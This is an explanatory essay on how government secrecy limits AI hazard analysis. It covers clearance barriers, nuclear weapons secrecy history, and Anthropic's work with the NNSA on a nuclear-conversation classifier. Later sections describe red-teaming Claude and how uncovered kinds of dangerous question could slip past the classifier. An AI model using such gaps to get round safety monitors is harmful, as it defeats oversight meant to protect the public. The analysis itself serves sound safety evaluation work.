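# Classified threat knowledge in identifying the hazards of AI

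## What does secrecy keep out of an AI hazard analysis?

Classified threat knowledge is information about weapons, cyberattacks and hostile groups that a government keeps secret by law. General-purpose AI models answer questions on almost any subject, and a few answers could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. How much they would help depends partly on facts the public does not have, such as the step at which earlier attempts failed. Specialists in weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies know some of these facts, but the people who build AI models and the outside researchers who review them mostly do not.

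### Hazards and safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of safety arguments for AI, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Hazard identification is the step in a safety analysis that lists the ways a system could lead to serious harm. Engineers keep a running record of each hazard's source, severity and treatment in a hazard log.

The hazard log for a model that can discuss laboratory biology might include an entry about a user with some training who asks why a culture of a dangerous pathogen keeps failing, and gets from the model a fix that the user could not have found elsewhere. The entry would also include the name of the person who raised the hazard (say, a microbiologist at a workshop), an estimate of how many people could die, and a list of what the developer did about it, such as training the model to refuse and filtering its answers.

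The log feeds into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that a safety case starts from a top-level claim that the system is acceptably safe and breaks the risks down into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. A hazard that nobody listed gets no claim, no test and no safeguard. The argument therefore also needs a completeness claim, which states that the list leaves out no important hazard.

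No test can show that a list of a system's hazards is complete, so an engineer can only support that claim by describing how the search was done, who took part and what they knew. The search is harder than usual for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) attributes this to the models' opaque inner workings and open-ended uses, which make it difficult to predict whether and how they will cause harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* adds that the field has not settled which hazardous events a developer should look for, or who should decide. Developers' published safety frameworks mention workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* found no systematic method in them. A workshop can identify only hazards that at least one participant knows about and is free to discuss.

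### How classification works

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law or order because its release could damage national security. In the United States, an authorised official classifies it as Confidential if disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause such damage, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. The United Kingdom also has three levels, Official, Secret and Top Secret, but Official covers nearly all routine government work.

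The United States may soon eliminate its Confidential classification level. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a participant asking in March what analysis lay behind eliminating it. The office, which oversees the classification system, passed the question on without answering it.

A clearance is a government decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Even with a clearance, a person sees only the classified information that a task requires, under the need-to-know rule, and some intelligence is held in compartments that require separate approval. Information stays classified after someone leaks it, so a cleared expert who finds a secret on a public website still cannot confirm to an AI company that it is correct.

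Restricted Data is the US legal category for information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel. This information is secret from the moment it is created, without an official deciding to classify it, so a private researcher who works out a weapon design without government help may have produced Restricted Data. For ordinary secrets, an official must first decide to classify, and under the current rules officials should not do so when they significantly doubt the need.

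Much dangerous or awkward information is not classified. Controlled unclassified information is material that a law or government-wide policy tells agencies to protect, such as some technical data under export control. Its readers need no clearance, though they may need a legitimate government purpose. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) describes draft legislation that would further limit public access by letting the defense secretary refuse requests for this material. Other information is merely sensitive, meaning that no government rule restricts it but its holder chooses to withhold it. A developer's unpublished test questions about pathogens are usually of this kind. The developer can show them to a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, which would not be enough for an agency to share a Secret document.

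### A barrier with two sides

An official who shows classified threat knowledge to uncleared engineers risks prosecution. Training the model on that knowledge instead does not solve the problem, because an outsider with the right prompts could extract the contents of any confidential file in the training data (Fortune, 2026). The model would therefore need the same protection as the secrets. Even a list of test questions can reveal what an agency worries about. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency, had to work around these constraints when they built a filter for nuclear conversations.

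The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, concludes in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that only the federal government can and should assess AI systems comprehensively for capabilities relevant to national security. That fairly describes who holds the threat knowledge but leaves out what the companies hold.

Developers guard their model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, because anyone with a copy can run the model and train away its safeguards. Developers also hold their users' conversations under privacy terms and law, and an agency would need those records to find out whether people are actually asking the questions it fears. As a result, the specialists best able to recognise misuse cannot see some of the most useful evidence of it.

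Fear of espionage has led AI companies to tighten their security. OpenAI has installed fingerprint scanners around its offices and keeps some systems off outside networks, according to Wilkins in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that developers are recruiting former intelligence staff. These precautions may not be enough to reassure an agency. In December 2026, Mehta reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic below the third of five security levels devised by the research organisation RAND. The third level is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and the two above it are meant to stop capable states.

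The US government wants more exchange with AI companies across the secrecy barrier. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 called for deeper partnerships with these companies and told agencies to help guard frontier models and the data centres that run them. Such partnerships still need people who are legally allowed to see both sides' material.

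### Why companies cannot simply clear their staff

Some AI company staff hold clearances. OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist*, a job advertisement, describes a team that gets employees the clearances and briefings that classified programmes require. But neither an engineer nor an employer can apply alone. The company first needs a facility clearance, a finding that the organisation is fit to handle secrets. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide by Jones on a recruitment site, quotes the federal rule that a contractor "cannot apply for its own entity eligibility determination". A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, normally because a contract calls for classified work. A developer that wants classified knowledge only to improve its own hazard list has no such contract, unless an agency decides that it wants the work done.

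The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) processes these applications. It is responsible for 85% of the federal government's clearance decisions, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025). According to Jones, DCSA receives roughly 1,500 to 1,700 facility applications a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete.

Part of the application concerns foreign ownership, control or influence. The company must disclose its foreign investors, debts and agreements so that DCSA can judge whether another government could put pressure on it. In the March 2026 minutes, an industry representative complained that one question, about any agreements with foreign persons, takes months of internal coordination to answer because it covers irrelevant commercial deals. Large AI developers sell in many countries and raise money from investors abroad, so the question is a heavy burden for them.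 DCSA aims to finish 90% of facility clearance and foreign-ownership cases in 14 days and the rest in 30, but these targets are little indication of current waits.

Only US citizens can obtain a US security clearance, which excludes many of the people who understand the models best. A narrow exception, the limited access authorisation, goes no higher than Secret and does not cover Restricted Data. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) lists the citizenship rule among the barriers to bringing outside specialists into government in an AI emergency. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share who could not get a clearance must be smaller, since the 70% includes naturalised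 citizens and Americans who studied abroad. There are no public data on the citizenship of staff at each company.

Export controls can restrict access by nationality even where nothing is classified. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for any release of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign persons, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Just Security's analysis, a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber test may itself release export-controlled information to whoever runs it, and companies will probably keep some employees, especially Chinese nationals, away from certain weapons-related tests that help developers find hazards.

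Cleared staff may read and discuss classified information only in approved rooms and on approved computers. An industry representative told the March 2026 meeting that accrediting a facility takes 12 to 18 months. Congress has authorised a pilot scheme that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's shared systems, which could spare some organisations the cost of building their own.

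Waiting times for individuals are better documented. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) covers the whole executive branch but counts only the fastest 90% of cases. It groups positions by risk, with Top Secret clearances in the high-risk group and Secret clearances in the moderate-risk group. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, published DCSA's 2026 averages for contractor staff. These averages include the slow cases and cover the category an AI company's employees would normally fall into.

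| Measure | Top Secret or high risk | Secret or moderate risk |
|---|---|---|
| Executive branch, fastest 90%, January to March 2026 (Performance Accountability Council) | 148 days | 85 days |
| Executive branch target (Performance Accountability Council) | 75 days | 40 days |
| Contractor staff, average of all cases (ClearanceJobs) | 243 days | 197 days |

Of the 243 days, 126 pass after the investigators have finished, while officials decide on the result. Older figures are less reliable. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found that 86% of the timing data it analysed was inaccurate and that much of what agencies reported between 2020 and 2024 understated the waits.

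Many workers start sooner than these numbers suggest. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of people in vetting can join their agency on a preliminary decision, though starting work is not the same as getting access to Top Secret files. The head of the Pentagon office that hears clearance appeals told the March meeting that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. Most of the exclusion happens before anyone applies, so that figure does not capture it. It leaves out non-citizens and employees of companies without a sponsor.

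Clearance delays alone can keep a safety team from learning about a hazard in time. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. A developer that first applied for Top Secret clearances when such a review began would, at the average pace, wait another seven months after it ended. Clearing a few employees early still leaves a barrier inside the company, because a cleared employee may learn that a hazard is missing from the log but be unable to tell the colleague who keeps the log what it is.

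### The problem for a completeness claim

Suppose an agency knows of a route to a weapon that the open literature does not describe. A developer without that knowledge may leave the route off its list of hazards, and nobody at its workshops could notice the omission. The developer can still report what it searched and whom it asked, but it has no good grounds for saying that nothing important is missing. Access to the agency's files would fill this gap, which the developer cannot fill by working harder, but the list could still be incomplete because a new model may create hazards that no agency has met.

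Claims from a cleared expert are also hard to check. A reviewer normally checks a safety case by tracing each claim to its evidence and then looking for evidence against it. When the source is secret, the reviewer can trace the claim only as far as the expert's word.

Secrecy can leave readers with little information about a hazard, as it did with tests of Anthropic's Mythos model on classified government systems. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June 2026 that, according to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for protecting national security systems, the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official later told Finley that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The two accounts describe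 hazards of very different severity, and a reader without a clearance cannot tell which is right.

A claim to have found every hazard involving weapons or cyberattacks is therefore well founded only if people with the relevant secret knowledge helped with the search. Ordinary reviewers are not allowed to examine the evidence behind those people's contributions.

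## Why do cleared government experts hold this knowledge, and how much does it add?

Cleared experts hold threat knowledge for different reasons in each field. The law keeps almost everyone else from gaining design experience in nuclear weapons, while most of the science in biology and chemistry is public. A developer therefore gains more from a cleared expert's help with nuclear weapons than with biology or chemistry.

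### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear secrecy began with scientists rather than officials. In 1939 and 1940, physicists in the United States, several of them refugees from Europe, began withholding their papers on fission because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes two of these papers. One reported measurements showing that graphite would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. The other paper was about a new element, plutonium, which might have given Germany an easier route to a bomb than enriched uranium.

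Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act left basic science free and restricted only the related technology. Drafters found it hard to separate the two, and the Act that Congress passed in 1946 created the Restricted Data category, which covered nearly all information about atomic energy.

A separate ban explains why design experience is so rare outside government. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly take part in developing an atomic weapon outside the government's programme. A physicist can learn the underlying science at a university, but can legally practise weapon design only inside that programme, mainly at the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore laboratories. Even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had 50 fully experienced designers, according to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a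 CIA journal. A laboratory needs roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into such a designer. Retired designers must still keep the secrets they learned, so an AI developer that hires one gets help only with questions the designer may lawfully answer.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Medicine, farming and industry depend on knowledge of pathogens and toxic chemicals, and researchers publish most of it. Governments restrict a smaller body of material, including records of their own former weapons programmes, intelligence about groups that want such weapons, and some research into the practical obstacles an attacker would face.

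In biology, US officials call this research biological threat characterisation. According to CISSM's *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019), a 2004 presentation set out such work for a planned federal biodefence laboratory, and officials originally intended all of it to be classified. Watson, Watson and colleagues surveyed specialists for *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government* (2017) and concluded that the federal government needs this research. They also called for continued oversight and more discussion of which experiments nobody should do.

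Laboratory results cannot show who would attempt an attack. A commentary published by PRI (2016), a public radio organisation, argued that assessing bioterrorism also requires people who understand terrorists' intentions, motivations and capabilities. The government does not always bring these people together with the scientists. In 2011 and 2012 a federal advisory board considered whether researchers should publish experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Research published by Harvard's Belfer Center found that the intelligence units responsible for assessing such threats did not have the manuscripts and could not follow the board's discussions. Without that information, a clearance would not have helped those analysts identify a hazard in the experiments.

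### Cyberattacks

Some of the most valuable secrets in cybersecurity are software flaws that a government has found but not reported to the software's maker. An agency can use such a flaw for spying or sabotage until the maker fixes it. Agencies also hide what they know about an adversary's methods, because the adversary would change those methods if it learned they were known.

Governments know from their own operations what a well-funded state can already do. A developer needs this baseline to judge how much a model adds, since advice that would greatly help a criminal gang may be useless to an intelligence service. Commercial testers can supply only part of it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting AI companies from attack, reports that commercial teams can imitate persistent criminal groups and some leading state-backed attackers, but that the most capable states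 far exceed them.

Cyber secrets go out of date faster than nuclear ones. A bomb design from the 1960s is still dangerous, but a software flaw loses most of its value once users have installed the fix.

### What a secret can add to a hazard list

Secret knowledge can reveal a hazard that outsiders would miss. In 1940, someone using published physics to list the routes to an atomic bomb might well have included enriched uranium but left out plutonium.

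More often, outsiders know about a hazard but not which step limits an attacker. German physicists knew that a reactor needed a moderator, but they wrongly ruled out graphite and pursued a material they could not get. A developer that knew of a comparable obstacle in a modern weapons programme could test whether its model helps users overcome it. Without that knowledge, the developer may spend its effort testing for textbook facts that were never an obstacle to attackers.

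Cleared experts may also know how severe a hazard is, because they have seen the results of weapons tests or past programmes. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to judge whether models help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it considers scenarios aimed at causing 100 or more casualties. An evaluator who applies that threshold needs evidence to estimate casualties, and the best evidence may be secret.

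The likelihood that some actor would try is harder to establish from public evidence. Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* describes a survey in which 59 experts disagreed widely about the risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) found that methods of testing AI models for misuse rely on different assumptions about the attacker. Intelligence agencies have files on real groups and could replace some of these assumptions with facts.

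However, governments with access to secrets have often misjudged what others were doing. Dennis points out that the United States built its first bomb in the false belief that it was racing Germany. Before the 1991 Gulf War, intelligence agencies apparently expected Iraq to start where other nuclear states had begun, and did not realise it was enriching uranium with a 1940s type of equipment.

Forecasting research gives another reason for caution about how much classified information adds. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, reports that intelligence analysts with classified information and skilled amateurs performed about equally well when both groups used prediction markets, in which participants bet on outcomes. Amateurs are often said to have beaten these analysts by 30%, but the review explains that their winning result came partly from a better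 way of combining individual forecasts. The questions were mostly about world politics, so the results could differ for a technical question about a weapon.

Classified knowledge can also show that an apparent hazard is not real. A cleared designer may recognise that a weapon confidently described by a model would not work, which saves the developer from building safeguards against it. Public knowledge is sometimes enough. Dennis, who had no access to classified material, doubted that the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan could have sold Libya a usable kit for making nuclear weapons, because it was unclear who there had the skills to use one. A cleared expert may be unable to explain such a judgement, because telling people that a published design fails would help them rule it out and look for another.

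### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began a secret project to find out whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" and without access to classified information, could produce a credible design for an atomic bomb (quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*). France had become the fourth country to get the bomb in 1960, and analysts at the time called whichever state would get it next the "Nth country".

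The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, describes how the project worked. Livermore chose two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The team could use any published source and ask for unclassified computing and technical help, but had to avoid classified information. A committee of laboratory staff communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody could reveal a secret through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The physicists still held clearances, because any weapon design they produced would automatically be classified as Restricted Data.

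Dobson and Selden chose a plutonium bomb over a uranium design they could have finished much sooner, partly because they found the plutonium problem more challenging. They completed a final draft report by December 1966, after about three person-years of work. The design underwent a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, but they learned whether it could work only after their final briefing at Livermore. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, then told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

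Fulton, at the State Department, told a colleague in *Briefing on Nth Country Study* that the result had fairly serious implications for arms control. The result is good evidence that a small team could reach a credible fission bomb design without official secrets. A hazard analyst at the time could have listed this possibility without a clearance, but would have needed someone like Frank to confirm that a particular design worked and to say how powerful it would be.

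The experiment does not show that any group of physicists could do the same. Frank doubted that they could, and placed the three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The three also worked at a weapons laboratory, used its computers and recorded "possible security leak[s]" both there and in published work. The reviewers who declassified their report removed the details of those leaks and the bibliography, so a reader without a clearance cannot check how much the team relied on ordinary publications.

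No one built the bomb, either. By the report's estimate, an Nth country would need a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, with several hundred staff, to produce 50 kilograms of plutonium. The physicists also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, without test explosions.

### United States v. The Progressive

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, sent the Energy Department an article about how the hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy. The department replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and went to court to stop publication. The author, Howard Morland, said all his information came from unclassified sources.

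The physicist Hans Bethe testified for the government that the article contained design ideas that were not in the public literature. A defence statement in *The United States vs. The Progressive* argued that an independent panel might well find that many competent scientists could work out the secret from public documents.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren sided with the government and temporarily barred publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that nobody could build such a bomb in a basement, since it takes a large industry and a group of skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build one sooner. He also reasoned that even if some of the facts were public, it took expertise to select the relevant ones and put them together.

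This point about combining facts applies to language models, which can search and summarise far more text than one journalist can. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, exercises with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to a view of the model as a research aid that could not produce truly novel insights. Anthropic has since released more capable models, but even a model that cannot produce novel insights could help a user assemble published facts as Morland did.

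The magazine asked the court to lift the ban, partly because two government reports with information on the bomb had been on open shelves at the Los Alamos library for several years. Officials had declassified them by mistake. Warren refused in June, holding that the mistake had not put the information in the public domain and that newspaper articles on the subject were only speculation. He relied on an earlier ruling that readers give far more weight to a statement from an official in a position to know. Cleared experts who review a model's answers may likewise confirm that an answer is correct by marking it as dangerous.

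The secret came out anyway. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an entry in a university legal encyclopedia, recounts that physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, and Morland's article appeared in November 1979.

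The case shows that an outsider can arrive at information that officials consider a vital secret. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous the article was, because the government dropped the case before a higher court ruled. Warren noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American explosion, and took this as a sign that the information was hard to obtain. A shortage of industrial capacity and practical skill could also explain this.

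### Tacit knowledge

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully put into words, is crucial to nuclear weapons development. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, people who later wanted the bomb would have to partly reinvent it. On this view, access to secret documents removes only some of the difficulty.

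The Soviet bomb supports the argument. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by Mackenzie and Spinardi based on their research, describes how the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet scientists tried to copy it and needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Some of that time went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so lack of skill was not the only cause of the delay.

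Livermore's early history shows more clearly how access to secrets differs from skill. According to Dennis, the laboratory opened in 1952 with access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, yet its first two weapons tests failed. One explosion did not knock down the tower that held the device. The laboratory's designers had never built a nuclear weapon, though they had also made the task harder by trying new materials and techniques. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment succeeded at the same laboratory without access to secrets, but they only had to produce a design on paper.

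*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) gives a more recent example. Iran had plenty of information about uranium centrifuges, but many of its machines destroyed themselves until engineers found, by trial and error, that the fault lay in how technicians handled the parts. The problem probably delayed them by only weeks.

The need for tacit knowledge is therefore better seen as a delay than as a complete barrier. Dennis concludes that programmes without it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts could assemble a crude nuclear device reasonably quickly. The skills needed can also change. Dennis recounts that when biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories can now buy a machine that does most of the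 work.

A model that helps users diagnose failed experiments could lower the skill needed in a similar way. Evaluators already test for such help. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes one such test, which has 322 questions about practical virology written by specialists with doctoral-level training.

Many virologists without clearances have the practical experience to write and judge such questions. In nuclear weapons design, by contrast, nearly all Americans with practical experience work or have worked in the government programme. A developer that needs their judgement would gain more from working with them than from reading classified documents.

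### Do cleared evaluators find more hazards?

The historical cases do not measure how much a cleared expert improves the assessment of an AI model. To find out, researchers could give cleared and uncleared specialists the same answers from a model, then compare the hazards each group found and the false alarms it raised. The groups would need similar practical experience, or the results could reflect skill rather than access to secrets. Researchers could probably recruit suitable groups of virologists, but would struggle to find uncleared nuclear weapons designers.

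*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* identifies the main methods for testing AI models as automated tests, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and trials that measure how much a model helps people. None of these methods is normally used to compare cleared evaluators with uncleared ones.

A RAND experiment summarised in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* is typical of the trials with people. It randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64), but the models dated from summer 2023 and are far behind current ones. The trial tested how much the model helped an attacker, so repeating it with current models would still not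 show how much a clearance adds to an evaluator's work. If an agency has compared cleared and uncleared evaluators, it may have classified the results.

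## How did Anthropic and the US nuclear weapons agency build a test without exchanging secrets?

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the best documented attempt to use cleared experts' knowledge in a commercial AI product. Starting in 2024, the agency's specialists tested Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and later helped the company build a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. The two worked together without NNSA sharing its classified information or Anthropic sharing its users' conversations.

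### Testing Claude in a Top Secret environment

The work began with red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported in November 2024 that NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April. The pilot was to run until February 2025 and include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. It prepared Claude for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services.

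The secure environment mattered because testers might have to mention a secret step in making a weapon to find out whether Claude could explain it. On Anthropic's ordinary service, the question and the answer would have reached computers run by uncleared staff. In a Top Secret environment, the testers could ask any question and keep the transcripts.

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and the tests it has undergone, Anthropic wrote that "NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic." The card does not explain what the metrics measure. If one of them were the share of questions that drew a dangerous answer, engineers would learn how serious the problem was but not which answers to fix.

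### From risk indicators to a classifier

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators. These are releasable signs, chosen by cleared experts, that a request or model output is of concern. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that the indicators help distinguish possible weapons development from harmless discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Marina Favaro, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told WIRED that the list was controlled but not classified.

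An invented example of an indicator might be that someone asking about medical isotopes also wants to hide the work from inspectors. An engineer can train software to detect that combination without knowing which intelligence report or failed weapons programme made the agency worry about it.

Writing the list for uncleared readers probably made it less useful. NNSA has to leave out any sign that would itself give away a secret, or describe it more vaguely. An engineer at Anthropic cannot tell how often that happened.

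Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts content automatically, much as a spam filter sorts email. They could not test it on real conversations because of users' privacy, so NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic generated hundreds more from them, both concerning and benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.

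Anthropic ran these synthetic prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels of harmful or benign. Anthropic used the agency's comments to refine the classifier, then repeated the process.

NNSA's corrections to the labels could reveal some of what it knows, as with official confirmation in the *Progressive* case. The agency could limit this by judging prompts only against the releasable list, but then its specialists would not be using everything they knew.

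### The published test figures

Anthropic published three results from the test with synthetic prompts:

- The classifier detected 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons.
- It produced zero false positives, so it flagged none of the benign prompts.
- It gave the correct label to 96.2% of all prompts.

The shorter Anthropic announcement gave only the overall figure, rounded to 96%. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described it as the classifier's accuracy in determining when a conversation is likely to cause harm. The figure means that the classifier labeled 96 of every 100 test prompts correctly, though a reader could easily take Axios' description to mean that 96 of every 100 flagged conversations are dangerous.

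The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of harmful and benign prompts. Anthropic did not publish the mix, but it follows from the other results (this and the arithmetic below are our own calculations). If h is the harmful share, then 0.948h + (1 − h) = 0.962, so h is about 0.73. A test of 300 prompts would have had about 219 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and about 81 benign ones. With equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, the same classifier would have scored 97.4%. If only one prompt in 100 had been harmful, it would have scored more than 99.9% without being any better at finding dangerous questions.

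A test of this size also leaves some statistical uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 96% on 300 prompts runs from about 93% to 98%. The interval for the detection rate is wider, from about 91% to 97%, because that rate is based on only the 219 harmful prompts.

The classifier had no false positives on 81 benign prompts, but that is too few prompts to confidently rule out a false-alarm rate of, say, 3%. If it wrongly flagged a fraction f of benign conversations, it would get all 81 right with probability (1 − f)^81, which is 5% when f is 3.6%.

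All these ranges are calculated as if the prompts were a random sample of the conversations the classifier would screen, which they were not. Anthropic acknowledges that its synthetic data consisted of clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, while real conversations are often ambiguous. It also does not report whether the final figures came from new prompts or from ones already used to refine the classifier. Reusing prompts would inflate the results.

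### Live traffic and the problem of rare dangers

By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude traffic as an experimental safeguard. That percentage limits how much misuse the classifier can find, but Anthropic did not publish it. If the classifier covered half of all conversations and detected dangerous ones at the same rate as in the test, it would catch about 47% of them.

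Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, but the harmful share of real conversations is surely tiny, so a larger share of flags would be false alarms in real use. If people had a million conversations with Claude about nuclear topics and one in 1,000 were dangerous, the classifier would catch 948 of those 1,000 at the published detection rate. If it also flagged 1% of the 999,000 harmless conversations, it would add 9,990 false alarms, and only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

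The table shows the share of correct flags under other assumptions. The detection rate is 94.8% throughout, and 3.6% is the upper limit on false alarms calculated above.

| Dangerous share of nuclear conversations | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 3.6% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 49% | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 9% | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 1% | 0.3% |

Anthropic has published neither the share of live traffic that is dangerous nor the false-alarm rate for that traffic, so nobody outside the company can tell which of these cases is closest to reality. The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about the news when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, although Anthropic had taken its test result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

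Anthropic passes flagged conversations to a further step called hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several of them together. With that extra context, the system correctly recognised the conversations about the Middle East as harmless. A classifier that raises many false alarms can still be useful if a slower method sorts them out afterwards, because it reduces millions of conversations to a number that the slower method can handle.

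Anthropic cites an accidental test as evidence that the classifier catches real misuse. Some of its red-teamers, unaware that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts, and the classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than more synthetic prompts would be, because the red-teamers did not write theirs to test the classifier. But Anthropic does not report how many prompts they sent, and professional testers may ask more obvious questions than someone trying to avoid attention.

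Missed conversations are much harder to count than false alarms, because someone would have to read conversations that the classifier had not flagged and recognise the dangerous ones. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA can do this alone, since it requires access to both the conversations and the classified knowledge. In the example with one dangerous conversation in 1,000, even someone with both would have to read about 19,000 unflagged nuclear conversations to find a single miss.

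### Why a high score cannot show that the list is complete

The test figures measure how well the classifier recognises the kinds of danger in the test prompts, but they do not show whether NNSA's list included every important kind. NNSA supplied both the indicators and the examples from which Anthropic generated the prompts, so anything missing from the list was probably missing from the test too.

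Suppose there were ten equally common kinds of dangerous question and the list covered nine. A test of those nine could produce a detection rate of 94.8%, but the rate for all ten would be about 85%, because the classifier would not detect the tenth kind. A user could keep asking that kind of question indefinitely, whereas someone who got one of the listed kinds past the classifier once might be caught on the next attempt.

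NNSA's specialists are well placed to notice such a gap, and they may have looked for one, but Anthropic mentions only that they checked labels. To support a claim that the list is complete, the agency would also have to compare it with its classified knowledge and tell Anthropic whether it had withheld anything important.

### Khlaaf's objections

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, doubted that the project had achieved much. She explained her objections in Gault's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon. Will It Work?* (WIRED, October 2025).

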